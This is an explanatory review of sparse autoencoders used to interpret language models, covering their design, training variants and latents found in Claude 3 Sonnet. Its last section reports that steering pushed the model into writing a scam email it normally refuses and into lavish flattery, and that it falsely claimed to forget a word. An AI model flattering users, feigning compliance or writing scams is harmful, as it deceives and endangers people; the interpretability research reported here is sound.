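The next month, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) instead trained sparse autoencoders on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. They mentioned the residual stream only as another place to apply the method.

In earlier work on circuits, Elhage and colleagues had analysed the paths through one-layer models, but their method did not extend to models with an MLP, because the MLP's nonlinear function interrupts the paths. Bricken and colleagues therefore chose a one-layer model with an MLP, which they regarded as about the simplest language model that nobody really understood. It also took little compute to train for a long time, and each latent's effect on the token scores was close to linear and so easy to calculate.

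Researchers had first tried to train models without superposition, one of the remedies proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, which rules out superposition, the neurons were still polysemantic. To see why, suppose four features are equally common, never occur together, and each determine a different next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off.

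| The neuron is on for | Prediction when on | Prediction when off | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A only | A | B, C or D, equally likely | $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$ |
| Features A and B | A or B, equally likely | C or D, equally likely | $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ |

Training will favour polysemantic neurons because they give a lower loss than monosemantic ones. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture would not produce fully monosemantic language models, and turned to decomposing ordinary models.

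They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations and focused on one with 4,096 latents. The latent they examined in most detail responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98 per cent of those on which it was highly active. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. The neuron whose activity matched it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so somebody looking only at neurons would have missed it. A dictionary trained on a second transformer, with a different random starting point, contained a very similar latent, and the two latents' activations had a correlation of 0.91.

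Bricken and colleagues said they picked this latent and a few others because they were easy to test, but argued that most of the dictionary was interpretable too. Their results show that sparse autoencoders did not need the residual stream to succeed. However, a one-layer model has only one MLP, so its features cannot be spread over several, as they might be in the larger models the group studied next.

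### Features spread over several layers

Templeton and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models, this time on the residual stream halfway through the model. They expected the middle layer to contain abstract features, and they gave two reasons for preferring the stream to the MLP.

One reason was that training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream takes less compute than training one on MLP neurons. An autoencoder with $F$ latents, trained on vectors of length $D$, has about $2FD$ weights. With a million latents, that comes to about 2 billion weights for the residual stream of Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions, and about 8 billion for an MLP hidden layer four times as wide. Templeton and colleagues wanted up to 34 million latents on a much larger model, so the difference mattered. This reason doesn't favor the stream over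 the MLP's output, the vector that the MLP adds to the stream, because the two have the same width.

The other reason was what they call cross-layer superposition, in which a model spreads a feature over several layers. Suppose that the direction $d$ represents "this text is a contract", that the MLP in layer 17 adds $0.4d$ to the stream, and that the MLP in layer 18 adds another $0.6d$. A dictionary trained on either MLP sees only part of the feature, and may learn a confusing latent for each part. After layer 18, the stream contains the whole sum:

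$$0.4d + 0.6d = d$$

A dictionary trained at that point needs only one latent for it. Language model training doesn't particularly favor confining a feature to one layer, so Templeton and colleagues believed that many features in large models were spread across layers, though they did not measure how many.

Training on the residual stream solves only part of the problem. A dictionary trained after layer 17 would still find $0.4d$ and miss what layer 18 adds. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged this and thought features partly written by later layers would remain impossible to interpret properly.

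### Do latents persist from layer to layer?

If components leave most of the stream unchanged, a latent that becomes active at one layer should stay active at later ones. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues tested this in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2025) by training a single sparse autoencoder on the activations from every layer of a model, as Yun and colleagues had done with sparse coding. They trained one for each of eight models, including several Pythia models, GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 3B.

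For each latent, they calculated the variance of the layer numbers at which it was active, weighting each layer by the latent's strength there. A latent that is active only at layer 6 has a variance of 0, and one divided equally between layers 2 and 10 has a variance of 16. Over 10 million tokens, the typical latent was spread widely across layers, with a variance 54 to 88 per cent as large as that for all latents together. But on any single token, the variance was only about 1 to 10 per cent of that latent's overall figure. So a latent might be active at layer 4 for one token and at layer 9 for another, but seldom at both for the same token.

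Lawson and colleagues had not expected this, especially since the activations at neighbouring layers were fairly similar. They suspected representational drift, so they used the tuned lens to make the directions at different layers more similar, and found much the same pattern. Their result is compatible with that of Yun and colleagues, who found that the strength of each direction in BERT changed smoothly from layer to layer. That study averaged the 1,000 strongest activations at each layer, which could come from different tokens each time, so the averages could change smoothly even if each latent was active at only a few layers for any given token.

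The result also does not prove that the information disappears. The autoencoders rescaled activations before encoding them and kept only the 32 strongest latents for each one. Because the stream's vector grows longer from layer to layer, a feature of constant strength makes up a shrinking part of it and could drop out of the top 32 while remaining available to later layers.

The experiment also doesn't test whether cross-layer superposition is common. Lawson and colleagues treated the activation at each layer as a separate example. They thought joining all the layers' activations for a token into one long vector would be better for finding features spread over layers, but gave up this approach because it would not have shown how information moves between layers.

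### Which component wrote it?

The residual stream is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so it does not show which component contributed what. Halfway through GPT-2 small, 72 attention heads and six MLPs have written to it. If a latent for French text is active at that point, any of them may have contributed, as may the original embedding. In their circuit for indirect object identification, Wang and colleagues assigned each step to particular heads, which a dictionary for the residual stream cannot do by itself.

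Cunningham and colleagues partly traced what activates a latent in the last layer of Pythia-70M that predicts a closing bracket. They removed each latent in the previous layer in turn to see which removals weakened this latent most, then repeated the procedure for earlier layers. This produced a tree in which each latent depended on those before it. The tree showed that one latent influenced another, but not whether an attention head or an MLP was responsible.

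Researchers also kept working on the separate components. In 2024, Connor Kissane and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the combined outputs of a layer's attention heads, as Lawson and colleagues note. The same year, Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues looked for circuits with transcoders, sparse networks that learn to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. Even Templeton and colleagues wrote that they would ideally use transcoders for MLPs, but that cross-layer superposition made this especially difficult.

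The goal stayed the same when dictionary learning moved to the residual stream. Bricken and colleagues called decomposing a model "just the beginning" of the work and hoped to use it to start untangling circuits. Cunningham and colleagues wanted to trace how latents in different layers depend on one another and eventually explain how a model computes its output from beginning to end.

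## How does a sparse autoencoder recover features?

A sparse autoencoder is a fast, approximate method for sparse coding. Given many activations $x$, the task is to find one set of directions $d_i$, called the dictionary, and, for each activation, non-negative strengths $f_i$, most of them zero, so that the sum of the $f_i d_i$ is close to $x$. The linear representation hypothesis uses the same sum, but here both the directions and the strengths are unknown. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, credit Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang with introducing sparse codes over an overcomplete dictionary in 1993, and Bruno Olshausen and David Field with the idea of learning the dictionary from the data in 1996.

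Olshausen and Field's objective has two terms for each activation, the squared error of its reconstruction and a penalty proportional to the total of the strengths. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) write in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that algorithms for this objective typically alternate between two steps. The first step searches for the best strengths for every activation while holding the directions fixed, and the second adjusts the directions while holding the strengths fixed.

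### Why a sparse answer can be the right one

When there are more directions than dimensions, infinitely many combinations of strengths give the same activation. The three directions at 120 degrees from the earlier example add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths doesn't change the activation. The strengths (2, 0, 0), (2.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (3, 1, 1) all give $2d_1$.

Sparsity narrows the choice. Suppose at most two features are present at once. The three directions divide the plane into three wedges, and exactly one combination of nonnegative amounts of a wedge's two edge directions gives each point in that wedge. So $2d_1$ must be (2, 0, 0), and $d_1 + d_2$ must be (1, 1, 0). The ban on negative strengths matters too. Because $d_1 + d_2$ equals $-d_3$, a sparse method that allowed negative strengths would describe that point with one feature instead of two.

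The answer is correct only if the sparsity assumption holds. If all three features are present, with strengths (1.5, 1.5, 0.5), the activation is again $d_1 + d_2$. A sparse method will still return (1, 1, 0), and nothing in its output will indicate the error.

Compressed sensing, the mathematical theory of this kind of recovery, gives general conditions under which it works. If there are $N$ possible features and at most $K$ are present at once, the number of dimensions has to be at least on the order of $K \log(N/K)$, which Garg and colleagues also found for unrestricted decoding. For a million features with 50 present, that is about 500 dimensions, times some constant. The directions also have to satisfy the restricted isometry property, which means roughly that two different sparse lists of strengths never produce nearly the same activation. Random directions usually satisfy it, but nobody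 knows whether a language model's do. Related features, such as "cat" and "kitten", might have directions that are too close together.

These conditions assume that the directions are already known. Learning them takes many activations. Activations with only one feature present lie on a ray from the origin in that feature's direction, so with enough data the rays can be identified. Activations with several features present lie on flat slices of the space, and the slices meet along the feature directions. Even in the ideal case, the data don't determine the order or lengths of the directions, so researchers usually set every length to 1.

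### The autoencoder

The exact version of the search for strengths is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with a single learned step. It consists of an encoder and a decoder:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec} f + b$$

The vector $b$ is a learned centre, which the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. Each row of $W_{enc}$ is a vector for reading one latent from the activation, and each entry of $b_{enc}$ is an offset that makes its latent more or less easily active. The columns of $W_{dec}$ are the directions $d_i$, each of length 1. Training minimises

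$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The sum of the strengths is the L1 norm of $f$, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of sparsity relative to reconstruction accuracy. Researchers want to keep the number of active latents (L0) low, but small changes in the weights usually leave this count unchanged, so gradient descent can't reduce it directly. They penalize the L1 norm instead because it responds to such changes.

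Fixing the directions at unit length prevents the autoencoder from reducing the penalty just by rescaling. Otherwise, the encoder could divide every strength by 100 and the decoder could make every direction 100 times as long, which would shrink the penalty almost to zero without changing the reconstruction. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes, describes a different safeguard. The directions can have any length, but the penalty multiplies each strength by the length of its direction, so rescaling doesn't reduce it. Anthropic's team thought this was the most important change it had made to its training since Bricken and colleagues' paper.

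In the three-direction example, suppose the decoder has the correct directions, the encoder is the decoder transposed, and there are no offsets. The encoder then computes the strengths by taking dot products and applying ReLU, as in the earlier table.

| Activation | Dot products with $d_1, d_2, d_3$ | Strengths after ReLU | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2d_1$ | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | $2d_1$ |
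| $d_1 + d_2$ | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | $0.5(d_1 + d_2)$ |

The reconstruction is exact for one feature, but only half as long as it should be for two.

A trained encoder doesn't have to share the decoder's weights. Cunningham and colleagues used one matrix for both encoding and decoding, but Gao and colleagues initialize the encoder as the decoder's transpose and then let the two change independently during training. An encoder with its own weights can learn separate reading vectors of the kind Garg and colleagues described, which pick up less interference.

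### Training one

Researchers first run the language model over a lot of text and collect its activations at the chosen place. Tokens from the same document give related activations, so researchers shuffle the activations before forming batches. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) drew from a shuffled buffer of a million activations and found that shuffling mattered for a model that read 2,048 tokens at a time. Researchers usually rescale the activations too. Anthropic multiplied all the activations in each dataset by a single constant so that the same $\lambda$ would mean the same thing for models of different sizes.

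The default recipe in those notes takes 200,000 training steps with 2,048 or 4,096 activations each, or about 400 to 800 million activations in total. $\lambda$ starts at zero and rises to its final value over the first 5 per cent of the steps. A higher final value leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction less accurate. For one dictionary of 131,072 latents on the residual stream of a four-layer model, raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 10 cut the average number of active latents from 82 to 9 and increased the normalised squared error from 0.10 to 0.25.

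The researcher also has to choose the width, the number of latents. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error falls along a predictable curve as width increases. But wider dictionaries need more data. For autoencoders trained on GPT-2 small's activations, the number of tokens needed to converge grew roughly as the 0.6th power of the width, so ten times as many latents took about four times as many tokens. Larger language models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error.

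Reconstruction error can't determine how wide a dictionary should be. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a direction for every possible activation. It would be useless as an explanation. Bricken and colleagues spent a long time looking for a single number to measure whether an autoencoder was working, as test loss does for most neural networks, but found nothing satisfactory.

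### Dead latents

Sparse autoencoders often end up with latents that are never active. If a latent's input to the ReLU is negative on every activation, its strength and the gradient for its weights are always zero, so training can't change it. Researchers usually call a latent dead if it hasn't been active for 10 million tokens. Only about 12 million of the 34 million latents in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary were alive, and Gao and colleagues saw up to 90 per cent die when they did nothing to prevent it.

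Bricken and colleagues dealt with this by resampling. They periodically looked for latents that had stopped activating and reset those latents' encoder weights to match activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. This worked, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues complained that it made training settings hard to compare.

Gao and colleagues gave dead latents a job. At each step they took the error that the living latents had left,

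$$e = x - \hat{x}$$

and used the dead latents with the highest inputs, typically 512 of them, to rebuild $e$. They added the squared error of this attempt to the loss with a small weight, typically 1/32. The dead latents then receive a gradient that moves them towards whatever the dictionary is missing, for about 10 per cent more compute. Together with starting the encoder as the decoder transposed, this left only 7 per cent dead in their largest dictionary, which had 16 million latents and covered GPT-4. Anthropic reported under 1 per cent with neither resampling nor an extra loss, though for dictionaries of at most a few million latents.

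### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty has a side effect even when the dictionary is perfect. Suppose an activation is $2d_1$, the dictionary contains $d_1$, and $\lambda$ is 0.4. If the encoder gives the latent strength $a$, the loss is

$$(a - 2)^2 + 0.4a$$

The derivative, $2(a-2) + 0.4$, is zero at $a = 1.8$, where the loss is 0.76, lower than the 0.8 at the true strength of 2. In general, the loss is lowest at the true strength minus $\lambda/2$, or at zero if that would be negative. Here $\lambda = 0.4$, so a feature at strength 2 loses a tenth of its strength, one at 0.4 loses half, and one at 0.15 disappears.

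This is shrinkage, which statisticians knew from the lasso, a regression method with the same penalty. Gao and colleagues checked for it in trained autoencoders by keeping the same latents active on each token and searching for the strengths that best rebuilt the activation. In autoencoders trained with the L1 penalty, these strengths were higher on average than the original ones.

An obvious way to correct the shrinkage is to scale the strengths back up after training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried a version of this on a one-layer model, learning a scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but improved the reconstructions only slightly. The penalty had apparently also affected which directions the autoencoder learned, and rescaling doesn't change the directions.

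### Separating presence from strength

Rajamanoharan and colleagues' own solution, the Gated SAE, starts from the observation that the encoder has two jobs: to determine which latents are active, and to estimate how strong they are. Sparsity concerns only which latents are active, so they gave each job its own formula and kept the penalty away from the estimate of strength:

$$f = \mathbf{1}[W_{gate}(x-b) + b_{gate} > 0] \odot \text{ReLU}(W_{mag}(x-b) + b_{mag})$$

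The left factor is a switch, 1 or 0 for each latent, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. To save parameters, $W_{mag}$ uses the same reading vectors as $W_{gate}$, rescaled to different lengths. The switch has no useful gradient, so the penalty applies to the positive part of the number that determines whether it is 1 or 0. An extra loss term measures the error in rebuilding the activation from these same numbers, which stops the penalty from simply pushing them all down.

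Gated SAEs take up to 50 per cent more compute to train, so the paper compares them with ordinary SAEs that have 50 per cent more latents. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, the Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents for similar reconstruction quality. Raters also scored 342 latents from 0 (uninterpretable) to 2 (interpretable) without knowing which kind of SAE each came from. The Gated latents scored 0.13 higher, with an interval from 0 to 0.26, so they seem at least as interpretable, but the result doesn't clearly show that they are more so.

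With shared reading vectors, the Gated encoder is equivalent to a standard encoder that uses JumpReLU instead of ReLU. JumpReLU sets a number to zero if it is below a threshold $\theta$ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) used this simpler encoder in *Jumping Ahead* and trained a separate threshold for each latent.

For example, suppose interference gives a latent an input of 0.3 when its feature is absent, and the input is 2 when the feature is present. ReLU outputs 0.3 in the first case, which is a false alarm. Lowering the offset by 0.3 removes the false alarm but also reduces the output for the present feature from its true strength of 2 to 1.7. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 outputs 0 when the feature is absent and 2 when it is present.

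JumpReLU SAEs also drop the L1 norm and penalise the number of active latents directly. This brings back the gradient problem, because for any one activation a tiny change in the threshold almost never changes the count. The average loss over many activations does change smoothly, though, because raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.51 switches off every latent whose input lies in between. The training method estimates that change from inputs in a narrow window around the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, JumpReLU SAEs gave more accurate reconstructions than Gated SAEs at the same L0. A few latents, under 0.06 per cent in one dictionary of 131,000, were active on more than a tenth of tokens and tended to be harder to interpret.

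### Fixing the number of active latents

Gao and colleagues removed the sparsity penalty, leaving only the squared error as the loss. Their TopK autoencoder, which follows a 2013 design by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey, keeps the $k$ largest latents for each token and sets the others to zero. This avoids the shrinkage described above, because there is no penalty on strengths. It also lets researchers choose L0 directly instead of training several autoencoders with different values of $\lambda$ to see what L0 each produces. At equal L0, TopK reconstructed activations more accurately than ReLU, and its advantage grew with the width of the dictionary. In *Jumping Ahead*, JumpReLU did as well as TopK or slightly better.

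But TopK doesn't correct interference. With $k = 2$ and the simple encoder from the table, $d_1 + d_2$ still gives strengths of 0.5 and 0.5.

TopK also uses exactly $k$ latents on every token, which Gao and colleagues admitted was probably not ideal. A token in the middle of a legal argument may well carry more information than the marker at the start of a text. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) instead keep the $nk$ largest values across a batch of $n$ tokens, so the number of latents can vary from token to token. The table shows four of these rules applied to two tokens whose latents have inputs of (3, 2, 1.5) and (0.9, 0.2, 0.1).

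| Rule | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3, 2, 1.5 | 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 |
| JumpReLU, $\theta = 0.5$ | 3, 2, 1.5 | 0.9, 0, 0 |
| TopK, $k = 2$ | 3, 2, 0 | 0.9, 0.2, 0 |
| BatchTopK, $k = 2$ | 3, 2, 1.5 | 0.9, 0, 0 |

During training, a token's code depends on which other tokens are in the batch. That would be awkward in use, so after training a fixed threshold, shared by all latents, replaces the ranking. This makes the autoencoder a JumpReLU autoencoder.

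With the budget shared, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. BatchTopK beat TopK on both models in the paper, but the results against JumpReLU were less clear. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed activations more accurately than JumpReLU at every setting. When the reconstructions replaced the real activations inside the model, though, BatchTopK's damaged the predictions less than JumpReLU's only at the sparsest setting. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda didn't test the latents' interpretability, but assumed it would be about as good as TopK's. The method was still in use in 2026, when *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* trained all its autoencoders this way.

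### Nested dictionaries

Gated, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders all aim for a better reconstruction from a given number of latents. Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, reconstruct a little less accurately in exchange for a different dictionary. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) worried that wider dictionaries could lose general features. A narrow dictionary might have one latent for all punctuation. A wide one can have separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, and none for punctuation in general. Since a comma is always a punctuation mark, leaving out the general latent saves an active latent on each of these tokens.

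Their loss therefore adds up the errors of several reconstructions, each from a longer portion of the same list of latents:

$$L = \sum_{m \in M} \|x - \hat{x}_{1:m}\|^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents only, and the formula omits the usual extra term for dead latents. If $M$ contains 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the first 100 latents have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can without the others. A latent for commas would be a poor use of one of those 100 places, so general properties should come early and specific ones later.

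Researchers tested Matryoshka SAEs on artificial data with 20 dimensions, in which some features occur only when a "parent" feature is present. In a standard autoencoder, the parent's latent did not activate whenever one of its children was active. This fault is called absorption, and Matryoshka SAEs were meant to reduce it. The Matryoshka version kept the parent's latent active and recovered directions close to the true ones. This is encouraging, but the researchers built the data to have the hierarchy that the method assumes. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same latents from one training run to the next.

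### What a one-step encoder misses

All of these variants use the same shortcut, in which the encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix once and applies a simple function. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes this as amortised inference, because the autoencoder learns one rule for encoding all activations, whereas sparse coding would solve for each activation's code separately. The amortisation gap is the difference between the codes this rule produces and the best available codes.

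In the three-direction example, the gap can't be zero. Take the latent for feature 1, with reading vector $w$ and offset $c$, and ask for strength 1 whenever feature 1 is present at strength 1, with or without one of the others:

$$w \cdot d_1 + c = 1, \quad w \cdot (d_1 + d_2) + c = 1, \quad w \cdot (d_1 + d_3) + c = 1$$

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives $w \cdot d_2 = 0$ and $w \cdot d_3 = 0$. Since $d_1 = -(d_2 + d_3)$, $w \cdot d_1$ is also 0, so $c$ must be 1. But then the latent has strength 1 instead of 0 when only feature 2 is present. No choice of weights avoids this, and JumpReLU doesn't help, because it leaves values above its threshold unchanged.

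O'Neill and colleagues prove more generally that an encoder of this type must have a gap if features outnumber dimensions and two or more can be present at once, even where compressed sensing guarantees that a perfect solution exists. The theorem covers every possible sparse combination of features, and it doesn't establish how large the gap is on the combinations that occur in text.

A method that takes several steps can do better. Matching pursuit, for example, finds the direction with the largest dot product, subtracts that direction scaled by the dot product, and repeats on the remainder. For $d_1 + d_2$ it starts with a strength of 0.5 for $d_1$. The remainder has a dot product of 0.75 with $d_2$, so the strengths become (0.5, 0.75, 0). Two more steps give (0.875, 0.94, 0), and further steps approach the correct (1, 1, 0). *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) builds matching pursuit into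 an autoencoder. O'Neill and colleagues report that encoders with an extra hidden layer found more interpretable latents in GPT-2 than standard encoders did.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured the gap in trained autoencoders by replacing the encoder with a search for the strengths, using a relative of matching pursuit. The search improved on both kinds of encoder, but by less for Gated SAEs. When they allowed the search only 10 active latents per token, it did better with dictionaries trained at an L0 of about 100 than with those trained at about 10. The best sparsity for learning directions may therefore differ from the best sparsity for using them.

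It is unclear whether researchers should try to close the gap. Bricken and colleagues tried several classical algorithms before choosing autoencoders, partly for reasons of scale and partly because they worried that a powerful search might recover features the model itself can't read. An autoencoder's encoder and an MLP both multiply by a matrix and apply a simple function, so the autoencoder should be about as good at finding features as the layer that has to use them. This argument is reasonable for the next layer but weaker for a model with dozens of layers, which might clean up interference over several of them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues treat the question as open.

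### What the loss leaves out

The training loss contains only the reconstruction error and a measure of sparsity. Neither term refers to the text, so a latent need not match a property that a person would recognise. Researchers hope that sparse directions will also be meaningful.

The loss also doesn't measure how the model uses an activation. Suppose an activation extends 10 units along a direction that no later layer uses, and 1 unit along a direction that determines whether the model answers "Mary" or "John". An autoencoder that reconstructs the unused component perfectly but omits the name component has a squared error of 1. One that reconstructs the name component perfectly but misses a fifth of the unused component has a squared error of 4. Training therefore favors the first autoencoder, even though it loses the information that determines the answer.

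Training a sparse autoencoder makes no use of a latent's effect on the model's output. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because researchers can use that effect afterwards as independent evidence. In one such test, Anthropic zeroed or doubled the strengths of single latents in a four-layer model. Preliminary results suggested that the model responded more than chance would predict.

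The same notes propose including the latents' effects in the autoencoder's training loss. Multiplying a latent's strength by the gradient of the language model's loss with respect to that strength estimates how much the latent matters for the prediction. A new penalty then favours dictionaries in which few latents matter on any given token. In a brief trial on a one-layer model, the resulting latents looked about as good as the usual ones, but the team didn't consider this conclusive.

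End-to-end SAEs go further. Dan Braun, Lee Sharkey and two colleagues proposed them in 2024, and as Gao and colleagues describe the idea, the autoencoder learns from its effect on the model's output rather than from the squared error. During training, the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$ in the language model, the remaining layers run as normal, and the loss compares the resulting probabilities $p(\hat{x})$ with the original ones $p(x)$:

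$$L = \text{KL}(p(x) \,\|\, p(\hat{x})) + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. In the example with "Mary" and "John", leaving out the name now raises the loss a lot, while leaving out the useless direction doesn't raise it at all. Each training step takes more compute, because it has to run through the rest of the language model and back. Two different activations that lead to the same prediction also get the same loss, so the autoencoder could learn a direction that produces the right answer through computations the model doesn't normally use.

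## What have sparse autoencoders found in large models?

The directions in a trained sparse autoencoder come without labels. Latent 31,164,353 in one of Anthropic's dictionaries, for example, is a direction in the residual stream plus a rule for computing its strength on each token. Researchers have to find out what the latent responds to and whether the language model uses it.

### How a latent gets a label

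To interpret a latent, researchers usually begin by running the language model on a large collection of texts and reading the passages where the latent is strongest. These passages often share an obvious theme, but a latent, like a neuron, may respond to other things at lower strengths. Templeton and colleagues therefore also divided the range between zero and each latent's maximum into equal bands and drew random passages from each band.

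Both kinds of sample leave out the passages where the latent is inactive, so a label can be too broad without anyone noticing. Gao and colleagues give the example of a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word 'stop'" has perfect recall, because it covers every case where the latent is active, but poor precision, because it also predicts activity on "bus stop". They warn that the problem gets worse in wider dictionaries, where latents are more specific.

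Nobody can read passages for millions of latents, so language models write most of the labels and score them too. In simulation scoring, which Bills and colleagues used on GPT-2's neurons, a model uses the label to predict how strongly the latent activates on every token. Two other tests, detection and fuzzing, take less compute. In detection, a judge model reads the label and picks out the passages in which the latent is active. In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and says whether those tokens activate the latent.

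Like the scores for neurons, all three measure only how well a label predicts activations, not what the latent does to the model's output.

### Changing a latent's strength

To find a latent's effects, researchers change its strength and run the rest of the model. Templeton and colleagues edited the residual stream much as Cunningham and colleagues had, but they changed one latent at a time and chose its new strength themselves. Setting the strength to zero at one token is called ablation, and holding it at a high or negative value on every token is called steering.

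Ablating latents one at a time takes a separate run of the model for each, so the group often estimated the effects first. If $g$ is the gradient, with respect to the activation, of the difference between two candidate tokens' scores, the estimate for a latent with strength $f_i$ and direction $d_i$ is

$$f_i \,(d_i \cdot g)$$

On two prompts where they also ablated every active latent, these estimates had a correlation of about 0.8 with the real effects. The latents' activation strengths had a correlation of only 0.12 with those effects, so how strongly a latent activates on a prompt is a poor guide to how much it matters.

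An ablation can miss a latent's contribution if other latents carry the same information, much as backup heads hid the role of the name movers in GPT-2 small. Steering can show that a direction is able to produce a behaviour, but the model may not produce the behaviour that way in normal use. Templeton and colleagues usually had to push a latent beyond its maximum in the data, often to several times that value, to see an interesting effect. At about 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

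### The Golden Gate Bridge and other latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known dictionaries are from 2024 and were made for models that are now several generations old. In May of that year, Templeton and colleagues published three for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet.

| Latents | Dead at the end of training | Living latents (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
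| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

In each autoencoder, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

Latent 31,164,353, in the largest dictionary, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, and its weaker ones also occur on references to similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions. The researchers asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well the text fitted the label for about 1,000 activations. The fit was always good when the latent was strongly active and got worse as the activation weakened. They suggest several possible reasons for the poorer fit, such as a weak response to related ideas or interference between directions that aren't quite orthogonal.

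These ratings measure specificity, which is whether the text is about the bridge when the latent is active. Sensitivity is whether the latent is active when the text is about the bridge. The group found no rigorous way to measure sensitivity at scale. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, and this latent had the highest average strength of any latent in each one. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although they trained the autoencoder only on text.

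*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that when a latent labelled as the Golden Gate Bridge was held at ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The label was based on texts that activate the latent, while the steering used prompts on which it was inactive, so the result was an independent check of the label.

The bridge doesn't correspond neatly to a single latent, though. After the Golden Gate Bridge latent, the most active latents on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" respond to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases containing "Golden Gate", to "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and to landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

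Some latents seem to detect more than particular words. One in the smallest dictionary was active on a variable misspelled "rihgt" in Python, and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on misspellings in English prose. It was also active on division by zero. Setting this latent to a large positive value made the model invent an error message for correct code. Setting it to a large negative value made the model predict what faulty code would have printed without the bug.

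The researchers also found latents for the steps of an inference. They asked the model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and ablated latents to see which ones raised the score of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The five with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When they asked for his team's biggest rival instead, the California and Los Angeles latents, which aren't needed for that answer, had little effect. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, because on some other prompts the method found only latents for the input or the output.

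The researchers also checked whether they could have found the same things by looking at neurons. Of the latents they sampled from the smallest dictionary, 82 per cent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. Claude 3 Opus also wrote labels for 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, and on average the labels predicted the latents' activations better than the neurons'.

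Even the largest dictionary was far from complete. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of them. Concepts that were more common in text were more likely to have their own latent, and the chance passed 50 per cent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of living latents. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion living latents. The researchers thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and that finding them all with existing methods would take much more compute than training Sonnet had.

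### Latents related to safety

Templeton and colleagues also searched for latents that might matter for safety. They found some for security flaws in code, backdoors, scam emails, biological weapons, flattery and secrecy, and steering with them usually had the expected effect. When they set the flattery latent to five times its maximum, the model lavished praise on a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". When they raised the scam email latent, the model wrote a scam email it would normally have refused to write.

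In another test, a user asked the model to forget a word. A transformer can't do this on request, but the model replied as if it had. A latent for inner conflict was active just before the reply. When the researchers held that latent at twice its maximum activation, the model gave the word and explained that it couldn't forget it.

Labels can sound more alarming than the texts they describe. One latent is labelled "treacherous turns", an AI safety term for a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop doing so. The passages printed for it are mostly about things like companies introducing adverts once they dominate a market.

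The researchers were not surprised that such latents exist, because the model's varied training text includes many stories of betrayal and killer robots, and a model can represent lying without lying itself. When users asked Sonnet about itself, latents for ghosts, emotions and destructive AI became active, but the emotion latents might be active simply because the model was saying it has no emotions. The researchers thought it more useful to study when these latents become active than to show that they exist, and said their work did not show that any of them were useful for safety.
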